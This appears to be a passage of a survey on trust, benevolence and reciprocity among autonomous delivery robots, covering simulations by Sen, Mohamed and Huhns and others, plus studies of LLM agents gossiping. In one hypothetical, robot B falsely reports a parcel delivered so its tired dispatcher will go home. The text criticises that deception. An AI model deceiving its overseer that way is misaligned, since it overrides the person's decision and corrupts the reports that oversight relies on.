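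The effort of supervision also seems to matter. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they had approved code they didn't fully understand. This association doesn't establish that the effort caused the approvals, but it is a reason for caution about relying on constant checks.

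The same survey asked developers about granting agents more autonomy. In 66 per cent of the answers, they wanted the agent to be more reliable, for example by checking its own work or remembering the project. In 59 per cent, they wanted to be able to limit what it did, see what it was doing or undo its actions. One answer could count towards both. Limits and permissions alone came up in 34 per cent of the answers about autonomy, but in only 11 per cent of the answers to another question, about a single thing the developers wanted. This supports Bradshaw and colleagues' decision to include compliance alongside competence. Many developers would give an agent more freedom if they could control it better, even if they trusted it no more than before.

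Some designers now want agents to learn these preferences from their users. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers and found that they were frustrated with setting an agent's autonomy and that their preferences for oversight changed. The researchers then built a coding agent that adjusts its own autonomy based on its interactions with a developer over many sessions. This avoids relying on a fixed setting that stops fitting as the developer's preferences change. But like B with a dispatcher who approves everything unread, such an agent needs to tell trust from inattention, perhaps by occasionally asking the developer to explain a change before approving it.

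## Benevolence

A dispatcher may give robot B more freedom because B seems to mean well. Benevolence is one of Mayer and colleagues' three grounds for trust, but researchers use the word differently. It can mean an agent's disposition to help others without requiring anything in return, the weight an agent gives to another's utility when comparing options, or an observer's belief that an agent means well.

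An agent can be benevolent in one of these senses but not in the others. B may clear branches off the road because of a rule in its program, without working out who benefits. B may give A's deliveries a high weight but never help, because the drawbacks of helping have always outweighed the gain to A. The dispatcher may be convinced of B's goodwill only because B has a friendly voice.

All three differ from competence, obedience and reciprocity:

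| Meaning of benevolence | Why it isn't competence | Why it isn't obedience | Why it isn't reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to help | B may try to clear a branch that is too heavy for it | B stops to help without an order | B helps A even if A never helps B |
| Weight on another's utility | Valuing A's success doesn't tell B how to bring it about | B may refuse an order that would harm A | The weight stays the same whatever A did last week |
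| Observer's belief | The dispatcher may think that B means well and drives badly | The dispatcher may know that B helps only when told to | The dispatcher may know that B helps only to earn a favour |

### Helping without an order

Early definitions often confused benevolence with obedience. Several researchers in the 1990s called an agent benevolent if it accepted every request for help. Castelfranchi objected that universally benevolent agents would be neither autonomous nor rational. He was right about autonomy under that definition, since an agent that can't refuse leaves the decision to whoever asks.

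Mohamed and Huhns, in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, responded with a different definition. Their benevolent agent meets four conditions:

1. It helps voluntarily, without a command.
2. It intends its help to benefit the society it belongs to.
3. It expects no immediate reward.
4. It helps while pursuing a goal of its own, and helping neither prevents nor advances that goal.

Mohamed and Huhns conclude that this agent is autonomous because it decides for itself when to help. They strongly emphasize that it acts without being asked. This emphasis seems unnecessary, since one of their own examples is a search program that shares its results when another program asks for them. That program is still autonomous because it could have refused.

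Castelfranchi and others also thought it irrational for an agent to spend resources on other agents for nothing in return. Mohamed and Huhns reply that a helper gains in the long run, because its society does better and other agents may copy its example. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of help given from goodwill, since B is acting in its own interest if it clears the road only because it expects to benefit next month. The long-run gain is a better reason for a designer to build helpful agents than for the agents themselves to help.

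#### The mattress in the road

To study when such help is worthwhile, Mohamed and Huhns simulated cars on a road where mattresses sometimes fall. Steering round a mattress takes 5 clock cycles and removing it takes 10, so helping takes 5 extra cycles. Each car has a random time limit for finishing the road. A benevolent car keeps checking how much time it has left and stops helping once it has none to spare. By the same reasoning, a car rushing a heart patient to hospital would leave the mattress in place.

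Suppose n more cars arrive before another mattress falls in the same place. If nobody removes the first mattress, the total delay is 5(n + 1) cycles. If the first car removes it, the total is 10. The totals are equal with one later car, and with nine, removal saves 40 cycles, although the first car loses 5 cycles by removing it.

The simulation results fit this arithmetic. At every traffic density, average journey time was lower when all cars were benevolent than when none were, though the difference was small when the road was nearly full. The advantage disappeared once the mattress probability exceeded 40 per cent. New mattresses then fell so quickly that each removal helped few cars, and the helpers ran out of spare time.

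Mohamed and Huhns also varied the share of benevolent cars. Average journey times improved sharply once the share passed 20 per cent and changed little beyond 50 per cent. A simple calculation explains why the improvement levels off. If a share s of cars will remove a mattress, an average of (1 − s)/s cars steer round it before a helper arrives, so the total delay is:

5(1 − s)/s + 10

This comes to 30 cycles when a fifth of the cars are helpers, 15 when half are, and 10 when all are. The formula does not explain the sudden change at 20 per cent, which may be partly due to chance, since the simulated traffic was random and the full statistical analysis had not yet been done.

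Average journey times also don't show which cars lose time. In mixed traffic, a car that never helps loses at most 5 cycles to any mattress, and often the road is already clear. A helper loses 10 cycles to each mattress it removes, and it never drives over that stretch again. Cars therefore gain from travelling among helpers but not from helping. A company that owns the whole fleet has good reason to make its cars help, but the owner of a single car has little. The published graphs also omit the share of cars that arrived late, which would matter more than the average when a robot has a deadline.

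#### Boxes on a grid

An earlier experiment in *Benevolent Agents* (Mohamed and Huhns, 1998) produced more mixed results. Agents on a grid of 15 by 15 cells carried boxes to a target area. When another box was in the way, a benevolent agent put down its own box, moved the obstacle aside and continued. Other agents sidestepped it at random. The table gives the number of moves the agents needed to finish, averaged over three runs except in the first row, which reports a single run.

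| Situation | Without benevolence | With benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes block every way to the target | Never finished | 308 |
| Boxes are in the way, but agents can get round them | 577 | 435 |
| 3 agents and 21 boxes | 219 | 245 |
| 21 agents and 3 boxes | 142 | 140 |

Help was essential when boxes blocked every path, and Mohamed and Huhns concede that this contradicts their idea of benevolence as optional. With 21 agents and 3 boxes, no agent put down a box to clear the way, so benevolence could not affect the results. With 3 agents and 21 boxes, the helpers needed slightly more moves on average, but three runs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

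Benevolence helped most clearly when agents could get around the boxes but wasted time doing so. Helpers saved about 142 moves, a quarter of the total, but added about 13 pick-ups and 13 drops. A dispatcher could therefore let robots clear obstacles on busy routes, though the benefit may not be the same everywhere.

### When help takes the form of advice

Advice can be well meant and still wrong. *Exploring the effects of agent trust and benevolence* (Prietula and Carley, 1999) simulated agents that advised one another, judged the quality of the advice they received, and used those judgements to decide whose messages to accept and whether to send messages themselves. The experiment varied the agents' trustworthiness and benevolence, group size, the proportion of liars, and whether the environment was stable.

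In groups whose members were all alike, honest agents did better than liars, but benevolent groups did worse when the environment was unstable. In mixed groups, one to three liars were enough to reduce performance under every condition, even though the agents could judge who was trustworthy.

A plausible reason benevolent groups did poorly is that honest advice goes out of date when conditions keep changing. Suppose A tells B that the pharmacy's back door is open, but the pharmacist locks it before B arrives. If B keeps following A's advice because A means well, B will keep arriving at locked doors. The experiment doesn't show that this happened, but it is evidence against the assumption that a more benevolent group will always perform better.

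### Weighing another agent's interests

Hexmoor describes a model by Brainov and Sandholm in which agents form a preference network. Each link records the weight that one agent gives to another's utility. A positive weight means benevolence, a negative weight means malevolence, and a weight of zero means self-interest.

In the simplest case, A values an outcome at its own gain plus B's gain multiplied by the weight A gives to B. If dragging a branch aside costs A 5 minutes and saves B 20, A should do it when that weight is above 0.25 (5/20). An agent like this stops helping when nobody benefits, whereas Mohamed and Huhns's car would remove a mattress from an empty road as long as it had time to spare, because its disposition to help doesn't depend on how many cars are behind it.

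Attitudes can also pass along a chain, and the model multiplies the weights to find the result. Suppose A gives B a weight of 0.5, and B gives a rival company's robot, C, a weight of −0.4. A's derived attitude to C is:

0.5 × −0.4 = −0.2

The reasoning is that a gain of one unit for C makes B worse off by 0.4, and A counts B's loss at half its value. A is therefore mildly malevolent towards C, even though the two have never met. This is plausible if A judges C only by its effect on B, but A's goodwill towards B could also make A obstruct a robot that has done A no harm.

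The rule gives a stranger result when both links are negative. If A gives B a weight of −0.5 and B gives C a weight of −0.4, the product is +0.2, so A is benevolent towards C, as in the saying "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". This makes sense because C's success annoys B, which A welcomes. But A has no concern for C itself. If B stopped disliking C, A's apparent goodwill would disappear, and if B came to like C, A would become malevolent towards C.

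The principle can also fail outright. If A dislikes B for blocking the lane, and B dislikes C for the same reason, A would have its own grounds for disliking C. Suppose these justify a direct weight of −0.3. Adding the derived +0.2 would give −0.1, while letting direct experience override the derived weight would leave −0.3. Multiplication alone doesn't determine which rule to use. It seems safer to treat the derived weight as a first guess about a stranger, to be dropped once A has met C, than as a fact about A's attitude.

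Mutual benevolence creates a further complication. If A and B each give the other's satisfaction a weight of 0.5, a gain of 1 for A pleases B, which pleases A again, and so on:

1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 1.33

With weights of 1, the sum would grow without limit. A designer could avoid this by counting only each robot's direct gains, not its feelings about others, but attitudes would then no longer pass along a chain.

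### Judging whether an agent means well

The dispatcher has to infer B's weights and disposition to help from what B does. Zurek, Wyner and van Engers (2024), in *The Model of Benevolence for Trust in Multi-agent System*, introduced an early version of a model for such judgements. Lalieu, Zurek and van Engers (2025), in *Model of the Influence of External Signals on the Trust*, improved it and added a way to revise the judgement as evidence comes in.

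The model measures benevolence by what an agent will sacrifice. Every plan satisfies certain values to some degree, such as punctuality or saving battery power. An agent has a separate limit for each value, and will switch to a plan that suits somebody else only if:

satisfaction under the old plan − satisfaction under the new plan < limit

This must hold for every value. Agent A might therefore give up a lot of battery power to help agent B but refuse to be even slightly late. A single benevolence score would hide this difference.

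Suppose agent B is estimating how much punctuality agent A will sacrifice, and at first knows only that the limit is between 0 and 1. When A accepts a request, B raises the lower bound to the amount A gave up, unless the bound is already higher. When A refuses, B similarly lowers the upper bound to the amount A would have given up. B's estimate is the mean of the two bounds.

| What A does | Punctuality at stake | Lower bound | Upper bound | Estimate |
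|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | None | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Makes a short detour to open the gate | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Refuses to wait at the gate all morning | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

B should now expect A to accept a plan that sacrifices 0.3 and refuse one that sacrifices 0.4. Taking the mean is one way to handle the uncertain region between the bounds, but Lalieu and colleagues let each agent use its own method. A cautious robot could use the lower bound and ask only for favours no larger than those A has already granted.

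The method depends on knowing why an agent refused. Lalieu and colleagues assume that the observer knows which values were decisive and that the refusal came from a lack of benevolence, but they acknowledge that an observer often wouldn't know the values. If A refused because it had promised the dispatcher to stay on its route, B would wrongly conclude that A cares little about helping. B would also mistake obedience or reciprocity for benevolence if A accepted because the dispatcher ordered the detour or because A expected a favour in return.

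The bounds also move in only one direction. If A gets a new owner and then agrees to sacrifice 0.6 of its punctuality, the lower bound rises to 0.6, above the upper bound of 0.5, and the estimate of 0.55 is below what A has just agreed to sacrifice. Lalieu and colleagues do not consider inconsistent behaviour. They built the model in ASC2, a language for BDI agents, as a proof of concept, and left it to future experiments to test whether artificial agents would show the same patterns of trust as people.

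#### People's beliefs about machines

David Atkinson of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led a three-year project for the US Air Force on how benevolence affects people's trust in machines. The final report, *The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems* (Atkinson, 2015), stresses that trust and benevolence are different things. To consider a machine benevolent, a person must hold several beliefs about it, including that it has goodwill and no hidden ill will, that it has a stable intention to act favourably, and that it is competent. Evidence that the machine is acting against its own interests makes it seem more benevolent. If the beliefs about feelings, expectations and intentions are missing, people may still call the machine helpful.

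Including competence in benevolence makes sense if the question is whether the machine's goodwill will help anyone. But it blurs a useful distinction, because a dispatcher who thinks B means well but can't drive needs to keep those two beliefs separate. Acting against one's own interests is also hard to apply to a robot. A firefighter who enters a burning building visibly risks something, but B may have nothing to lose that it values.

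Atkinson also surveyed experts and decision-makers in autonomous systems. They rated the importance of 28 qualities related to competence, predictability, openness and safety, and then chose between a human, an autonomous system and another option in six scenarios. They said that getting results and avoiding harm mattered most. But the qualities they called important did not predict their choices, and no quality mattered in every scenario. Personality and risk tolerance affected their choices in some scenarios.

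This is a useful warning against designing B around what dispatchers say they want, but it is not evidence about benevolence, which was not among the four groups of qualities rated. Atkinson's team designed a separate experiment to test whether people in a simulated warehouse disaster would cooperate more readily with a rescue robot that seemed benevolent, but had not finished the trials when the project ended. They also found it too difficult to measure the internal states of a machine that might correspond to benevolence. The team explained what perceived benevolence might consist of, but did not establish whether it makes people rely on autonomous systems.

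One way to study perceived benevolence is to keep the damage constant and vary the apparent motive. *The Effect of Perceived Benevolence on Trust in Automation* describes an experiment in which 106 people could invest points in an artificial teammate called BRIAN. BRIAN lost all the points by mistake in one condition and stole them in another. This comparison separates incompetence from bad intentions, but it can't isolate benevolence, because theft also shows a lack of integrity.

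### Good intentions and the freedom to decide

Suppose B really does want the clinic's patients to get their vaccines, and everybody knows it. B is also a poor judge of what will help. When it changes a delivery on its own initiative, a good change is worth 4 units and a bad one costs 10, and B is right 60 per cent of the time. Each change is worth on average:

0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.6

B's initiative would be worth having only if B were right more than about 71 per cent of the time. Below that level, its benevolence makes matters worse because it keeps looking for ways to help. An indifferent robot with equally poor judgement would do less harm by following its instructions.

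Knowing that B is benevolent still helps the dispatcher decide what to do about it. Better training and a better camera would make B more useful, whereas the same upgrades would make a malevolent robot more dangerous. The dispatcher can also spend less time looking for sabotage and more checking B's judgement. In the meantime, B could still make its own decisions when mistakes would do little harm.

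Competence doesn't remove every problem. Suppose B drives superbly, correctly notices that the dispatcher has worked for twelve hours, and advises the dispatcher to go home. The dispatcher considers the advice and decides to stay until the last parcel arrives. B is still carrying the parcel, but reports that it has been delivered so that the dispatcher will go home and sleep.

This goes beyond the hypercritical help that Falcone and Castelfranchi describe, in which the helper serves an interest the other person overlooked, because the dispatcher had not overlooked the need for sleep. A preference network doesn't prevent the deception either. If B gives the dispatcher's utility a weight of 1 and measures utility by hours of sleep, the lie scores well. Even a correct measure of the dispatcher's wellbeing would not cover the right to make the decision unless someone had included it.

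People may nevertheless reward this kind of behaviour with trust. In *Prosocial Lies*, Levine and Schweitzer (2015) argue that earlier research confused deception with selfishness, and they found that lies told for another person's good increased trust based on benevolence. If people respond to robots the same way, learning of the lie might make the dispatcher more confident that B cares. But the dispatcher relies on B's reports to know when to step in, and one of those reports was false.

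B's concern could justify repeating the warning, or asking another staff member to take over if the dispatcher's tiredness was putting other people at risk. It doesn't entitle B to decide when the dispatcher goes home. After the lie, the dispatcher would have good reason to check B's reports more closely, even if B drives well.

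## Reciprocity

If robots A and B belong to different companies, neither benefits directly from the other's deliveries, but both can still gain by exchanging help. Under reciprocity, a robot helps another based on the help it has received or expects to receive later. The help it gets can make up for the effort it spends, even if its only goal is to complete its own work.

Suppose both robots collect parcels from one depot and drive back after each delivery. A is going three kilometres along the river road, and B has a parcel for a house two kilometres along it. B would use 4 units to deliver that parcel, one for each kilometre there and back. If A carries it along with its own parcel, the extra load uses 2 of A's units. The next day, B does the same for A. Each robot has then used 2 units to help the other and saved 4.

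Such exchanges work when favours take the helper less effort than they save the other agent, and each agent can sometimes help. The robots could also pay each other, but Sen (2002) argues in *Believing others* that time is better to trade than money because nobody can store it. If A has a free hour this morning, it can't keep that hour for later, but it can use the hour to help B and earn B's help in return.

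### Why exact repayment fails

In *Reciprocity*, Sandip Sen (1996) argues against simple repayment, in which agents help only those who have already helped them, because no agent would help first and so none would ever help. The tit-for-tat strategy avoids this deadlock by cooperating on the first occasion and then copying whatever the partner did last time. Sen replies that this initial cooperation is just an assumption, and that tit-for-tat agents that started by refusing would go on refusing forever.

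Tit-for-tat also ignores the size of a favour. In Sen's example, A spends five minutes collecting B's photographs from a shop and then asks B for a two-hour drive to the airport. Under tit-for-tat, B agrees, and agrees again if A repeats the request before B needs anything. Repaying each favour with one favour would stop the repeats, but B would still spend two hours repaying a five-minute favour.

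Repaying minute for minute doesn't solve the problem either. A robot that never gave more than it had received would refuse every first request. After receiving a five-minute favour, it would refuse to do a six-minute one, even if that saved its partner an hour.

### Sen's rule

Sen's solution is to let the agent help with a certain probability:

chance of helping = 1 / (1 + exp((C − βC_avg − balance) / τ))

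C is the extra cost to the helper of doing the other agent's task along with its own. C_avg is the average cost of the helper's tasks. The balance is what the helper has saved through the other agent's help, minus the cost of helping that agent so far. β sets how large a favour the helper will consider for a stranger, and τ sets how sharply the chance of helping changes as cost or balance changes.

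Suppose B asks A for a favour with C = 3, A's average task cost is 2, β is 0.5 and τ is 1. With a balance of 0, the exponent is 3 − 1 − 0 = 2, and the chance that A helps is 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. If B's past help has given A a balance of 4, the exponent is −2 and the chance is about 0.88.

| A's balance with B | Chance of a favour costing 1 | Chance of a favour costing 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
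| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The chance never reaches zero, so somebody will eventually do a first favour. A designer can raise β to make this happen sooner. At β = 2, A would do the 3-unit favour for a stranger 73 per cent of the time. With a very small τ, A would almost always do favours below a certain cost and refuse those above it. τ has to suit the units of cost. If a designer switched from minutes to seconds and left τ at 1, the curve would become sixty times as steep.

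A favour can change the two robots' balances by different amounts. After A carries B's parcel along the river road, A's balance with B is −2 but B's balance with A is +4. Sen's 1996 paper treats one balance as the negative of the other, and the 2002 paper corrects this. Because the amounts differ, both robots have a balance of +2 once B has returned the favour. Two agents that keep exchanging useful favours therefore become increasingly willing to help each other.

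The 2024 paper *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* describes learning agents that similarly track how much each has raised or lowered the other's expected returns. These agents can punish harm as well as repay help, whereas Sen's agents can only refuse to help.

### The package-delivery experiments

Sen tested the rule on simulated agents that carried parcels from a central depot along four straight roads. Philanthropic agents accepted every request for help. Selfish agents asked for help but never gave any, individual agents did neither, and reciprocative agents used the rule. Sen measured the average distance each kind of agent travelled to finish its deliveries, over ten random sets.

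When all agents in a group were of the same kind, philanthropic agents travelled about a third less than individual agents. Reciprocative agents did almost as well as philanthropic ones, as expected from the growing balances.

When Sen mixed selfish and reciprocative agents, which type did better depended on how long they worked together. In a group of 100 agents, 25 of them selfish, the selfish agents did better when there were few deliveries, because they could exploit each of the many reciprocative agents once or twice. After that, their balances were so low that they had to deliver nearly everything themselves, while the reciprocative agents kept helping each other and ended up doing better.

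Tit-for-tat agents had slightly lower average costs than reciprocative ones, by less than 5 per cent, but shared the work much less evenly. Sen doubts that such a group would last, since the agents doing the most work would have reason to change strategy. This is plausible if the agents have different owners, but a company that owned them all might accept the uneven workload for the lower total cost.

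The later experiments measured the average time to finish 500 deliveries, which was about 2,000 units for an agent working alone. With β at 0.5, reciprocative agents beat selfish ones until the selfish share reached about 80 per cent. With β at 2, selfish agents did better in every mixture. At a selfish share of 10 per cent, both kinds finished sooner with the more generous β of 2, but the selfish agents gained more from it. A designer who only wants fast deliveries might accept that, but one who expects owners to copy the more successful strategy should not. Sen's experiments did not test such copying, because the agents never changed strategy.

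### Sharing opinions

A selfish agent can exploit each reciprocative agent separately as long as they don't share information about it. Sen therefore let the helper replace its own balance with the sum of every other agent's balance with the agent asking for help. Selfish agents then had to overcome a bad reputation with the whole group, but they also had a reason to lie. The table shows the results with β set to 2.

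| Whose reports the helpers used | What selfish agents did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Took help | Selfish agents did better in every mixture |
| Everybody's | Took help and reported honestly | Selfish agents gained little, whatever their share |
| Everybody's | Separately ran down agents that had helped them | Reciprocative agents stopped helping each other once liars passed about 50 per cent |
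| Everybody's | Ran down helpers and praised each other | Liars overwhelmed the group once they passed about 20 per cent |
| Only those of agents that had given more than they took | Lied in either way | Reciprocative agents did better, given enough deliveries |

Collusion worked so well partly because the helpers added the reports together. Suppose A has lost 6 units to a selfish robot, and 25 of the robot's friends each report a balance of +10. The total is 244, so A will agree to almost any request from the robot. At worst, the reciprocative agents in the experiment did about 75 per cent more work than if they had never helped anybody.

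The last row shows results for what Sen calls learned trust, in which a helper believes only agents with which it has a positive balance. Selfish agents never help, so helpers never believe them. When half the group consisted of colluding liars, reciprocative agents needed about 1,630 units of time and the liars about 1,944, which was little better than working alone. With learned trust, reciprocative agents also moved ahead after about 100 deliveries each, compared with about 500 when they relied only on their own records. In a group of 500 agents, however, the liars again did better, because each reciprocative agent lost a little to each of many strangers.

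The method depends on Sen's assumption that helpful agents are honest, but he points out that a helpful agent may have a reason to lie. If B is a good partner, A could tell the other agents that B never repays favours, so that they leave B with more time for A. Sen suggests learning separately how helpful and how truthful each agent is.

Even honest reports can mislead if agents combine them badly. Younger (2004), in *Reciprocity, Normative Reputation, and the Development of Mutual Obligation in Gift-Giving Societies*, simulated agents that either shared food or stole it. When two sharing agents discussed a third, the listener adopted the average of their opinions. If a victim rated a thief at −40 and a friend who had not yet seen the thief steal rated it at +100, the victim's opinion rose to +30. Agents acted only on whether an opinion was positive or negative, so the victim would deal with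 the thief again. Younger sees some value in this because it let thieves rejoin society, but it also let them approach agents that would otherwise have fled.

#### Gossip among language models

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied gossip among self-interested agents built on large language models. In their main game, a donor can pay a cost c to give another agent a larger benefit b, and no pair meets twice. Nobody can repay a favour directly, so agents have to help those who are known to have helped others. Zhu and colleagues prove that public reports can sustain such help in a game without end if:

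γ ≥ c / b

Here γ is the value an agent puts on a gain in the next round, as a fraction of the value of the same gain now. In the river-road example, c is 2 and b is 4, so γ must be at least 0.5. If everybody knows which round is the last, nobody cooperates. Nobody has a reason to help in the last round, so nobody has a reason to protect their reputation in the round before, and so on back to the start. Even if nobody knows which round is the last, everyone refusing to help is still a stable outcome, so the proof shows only that gossip can sustain cooperation.

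In the experiments, an agent that was given or refused a donation posted a comment in one of five tones. Zhu and colleagues report that these comments increased cooperation, and that the agents gradually excluded those that never donated. The agents also resisted untruthful gossip by checking it against their own experience, an approach similar to Sen's learned trust.

Reasoning models helped when the incentives favoured it. Some chat models helped regardless, and GPT-4o mini donated 36 per cent of the time in a version without gossip, where a self-interested agent would never donate. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) similarly warns that current language models judge reputations too leniently to prevent exploitation reliably. A dispatcher using one to rate other companies' robots would need to check how many bad reports it takes to lower a rating.

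### Agents modelled on people

Sen designed his agents' behaviour himself. *Simulating Human Behaviors in Agent Societies* (Ruvinsky and Huhns, 2008) instead based its agents' behaviour on experiments in which the sociologists Simpson and Willer asked people to divide resources with somebody else. On average, people classed as altruists gave 40 per cent in private and 51 per cent in public, while those classed as egoists gave 22 and 46 per cent.

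Simpson and Willer also asked people to reward a donor for giving to a third person. Altruists matched 100% of the donor's percentage if the donor had given in private and 90% of it if the donor had given in public. For egoists, the figures were 86% and 64%. People apparently gave less credit for generosity that might have been for show.

Ruvinsky and Huhns turned these figures into four human-like agents and paired them with philanthropic agents that always gave half, selfish agents that gave nothing, and reciprocative agents modelled on Sen's. In the simple giving game, each agent had 8 units to divide on its turn. Selfish agents gained about 4 to 8 units more per round than the human-like agents. The human-like agents fell behind the reciprocative agents by less than 1 unit per round.

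In the second game, agents rewarded their partner according to what it would have given. Selfish agents gained no advantage over any of the human-like agents, which gave nothing to partners that would have given nothing. Selfish agents still gained 1.18 units per round over reciprocative agents, which occasionally helped an agent to which they owed nothing.

We can infer little about people from the human-like agents' losses in the first game. Simpson and Willer measured single decisions, whereas the simulation repeated those decisions for hundreds of rounds without letting the human-like agents learn. A real person would surely notice well before round 400 that the other side never gives. Ruvinsky and Huhns also assume that people treat software as they treat each other, and propose an experiment to test this. The second game is more informative, since it shows that agents can respond fairly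 generously to others' reputations and still give a selfish agent nothing.

### Newcomers, weak partners and credit-builders

Sen's rule treats newcomers neutrally. With the values used earlier, A will do a newcomer a favour costing 1 unit half the time and a favour costing 3 units about one time in eight. The newcomer can improve its chances by helping first. But an exploiter may pose as a newcomer. A robot that has taken so much help that A's balance with it is −3 has a 5 per cent chance of another small favour. If it can return under a new name, its chance goes back to 50 per cent. Sen assumes that agents can identify each other, and an open delivery network would have to ensure this, perhaps by registering each robot to an owner.

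A robot that is too weak to repay gets less and less help under the rule. If B's battery is so poor that B can never carry anything for A, and each favour costs A 1 unit, the chance that A helps falls from 0.50 to 0.27, then to 0.12 and 0.05. It falls just as fast for an agent that refuses to repay. B might be able to repay in another way, such as by reporting a closed road, if A counts the time this saves. In *Helping based on future expectations*, Saha, Sen and Dutta (2003) compare the cost of helping now with the savings expected from the other agent later. This comparison would protect B if it were due to get a new battery on Friday, but not if it were permanently weak.

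People don't always expect repayment in such cases. According to Neuroscience News, participants in one study expected friends or colleagues of equal rank to return a favour, but expected the existing pattern to continue between people of different status. An agent following that pattern would keep helping B because it had helped before. No setting of β will keep a one-sided exchange going forever, so if the owners want permanently weak robots to get help, they need an arrangement of this kind or some unconditional help.

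The rule limits the losses from a robot that builds up credit and then exploits it. Suppose B does A a series of small favours that save A 10 units in total, then asks A to spend 10 units on a favour in return and disappears. A agrees with a probability of 0.73, and if it does, it breaks even because it has already received as much as it gives. Under tit-for-tat, B could have obtained the same large favour after a single small one.

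Shared opinions increase the gains from this kind of fraud. Suppose B has saved each of ten robots 2 units, so their balances add up to 20, and then asks all ten at once for a favour that uses 10 units. Each robot sees the total of 20 and almost certainly agrees, so the group spends 100 units in return for the 20 it received. If B had to ask the robots one at a time, and each reported its loss immediately, the total would fall to 10 after the first favour and to 0 after the second, and the third robot would refuse. It is therefore as important for robots to report losses promptly as to report them honestly.

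The balance protects A even less when A entrusts something to B. If A gives B a box of vaccines to carry and B abandons it, A's loss may far exceed B's credit. Sen's formula determines when A should help B, not when A should trust B with a task, and a record of small favours is weak evidence that B can be trusted with one.

### What exchange does to autonomy

An agent that expects help can take on work it couldn't do alone. Suppose A can't reach the far bank, but B can carry parcels onward from the bridge. A's owner gains 10 units from a completed delivery and loses 10 from a broken promise. If B will help with a probability of 0.12, the expected value of promising a far-bank delivery is 0.12 × 10 − 0.88 × 10 = −7.6. If A has helped B enough in the past to raise that probability to 0.88, the expected value is +7.6. A can now accept far-bank orders, although its own battery and wheels haven't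 changed.

For those deliveries, however, A depends on B, so by Castelfranchi's account A is not autonomous from B. A may come to depend on B even more if A's owner stops updating its map of the far bank because B always does that part of the delivery.

Past favours also restrict A. With a balance of 4, A accepts a 3-unit detour for B 88 per cent of the time instead of 12, so B's requests now affect what A does. A can still refuse, but if it stops returning favours while still asking for help, B's balance with A will fall and A may lose B's help on the far bank. Sen suggests lowering an agent's balance each time it refuses a request, which would expose selfish agents sooner. It would also penalise every refusal, including one by a robot with an urgent parcel.

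An agent can even gain authority from the obligations others owe it. In Younger's simulation, an agent's obligation score was the sum of the other agents' opinions of it, and groups chose their leaders mainly by this score. Younger built in this rule because chiefs in some Polynesian societies gained their authority from gifts, so the simulation illustrates the idea but doesn't test it. Other robots might similarly defer at the bridge to a robot that had helped the whole fleet, even if it held no rank.

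An agent sometimes does better by staying out of such exchanges. Biswas and Sen (1998), in *Reciprocating with learned models*, found that acting alone was best when requests for help took too long, and that asking any agent that might help was best when requests took almost no time. When requests took a moderate amount of time, the best agents learned which others were likely to agree and asked only them, to avoid spending time on likely refusals.

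Reciprocity can also reduce the dispatcher's control. If A owes B several favours, the dispatcher has to allow for B's requests when planning A's afternoon. The dispatcher could regain control by ordering A to ignore those requests, but B might then leave A's next parcel at the bridge.

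## How trust, benevolence and reciprocity change autonomy together

When robot A stops doing favours for robot B, B may stop helping A in return, and may also stop trusting it with parcels. The dispatcher then has to arrange handovers that the robots used to settle between themselves. A model of only trust or only reciprocity would miss part of this, so a few researchers have built simulated agents whose autonomy changes with several of these factors together.

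### Benevolence as the link

Hexmoor and Poli (2003), in *Benevolence, Trust and Autonomy*, treat benevolence as central to the connection between trust and autonomy. Their abstract mentions supporting experiments but does not describe a mechanism. The separate accounts of trust and benevolence suggest how such a mechanism could work.

Suppose A can't cross the bridge, and B often carries A's parcels on from there without asking for anything in return. A concludes that B means well and trusts it with more parcels. It stops telling B which streets to take, and it also stops planning the far-bank deliveries itself. B, meanwhile, keeps interrupting its own work to say yes. B's goodwill has now changed autonomy in three places:

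| What happens | Whose autonomy changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves the choice of streets to B | B's autonomy from A, about the route | Up |
| A relies on B beyond the bridge | A's autonomy from B, about far-bank deliveries | Down |
| B lets A's requests interrupt its work | B's autonomy from A, about its own timetable | Down |

People easily overlook the interruptions because B agrees to each one. Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström note in *Towards Collaborative Adaptive Autonomous Agents* that a more willing agent may be easier for others to interfere with. They also treat an agent's choice to ask for help as a decision to lower its own autonomy over a task.

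A might rely on B in the same way without counting on its benevolence, if B drives well and the dispatcher has ordered it to help. Benevolence matters most when A can neither check what B does nor make it comply, since A then has little other basis for relying on B.

### Choosing the best-suited robot

In *Delegations guided by trust and autonomy*, Hexmoor, Rahimi and Chandran (2008) simulated agents that delegate tasks and try to find the agent socially best suited to each one. Benevolence, norms and exchanges of favours contribute most directly to an agent's autonomy and proportionally to its social suitability. Derived power, which presumably comes from an agent's relations with the others, adds directly to suitability. An independently assigned power ranking overrides suitability.

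In the delivery service, the dispatcher might have a box of vaccines for the clinic. B has often helped the clinic's porter robot, trades favours with A at the gate, and follows the rules of the road. A will open the gate for B and the porter will meet it at the door, so B can make this delivery with little interference and is a good choice for it. If several other robots owe B favours and give way to it on the bridge, B is an even better choice. But if the dispatcher has ranked A first for medical deliveries, A still gets the vaccines.

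A ranking of this kind quickly determines which robot goes and who is responsible for the result, but it leaves out what the robots have learned about one another. Social suitability is also an incomplete measure, because every household could welcome robot B even if its cool box were broken.

Hexmoor and colleagues define autonomy so that the agents with the most autonomy over a task are generally the socially best suited to it. Their simulation can therefore test whether the definitions work together as intended, but not whether autonomous agents make good delegatees. Testing that would require a measure of autonomy that leaves out suitability, such as the share of B's route decisions that nobody else vetoed.

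### Does trust raise autonomy or lower it?

In their abstract, Hexmoor and Poli say they discuss "tradeoffs between trust and autonomy" and present results that illustrate "the affinity" between them. A tradeoff suggests that an agent gets more of one by giving up some of the other, while an affinity suggests that the two go together.

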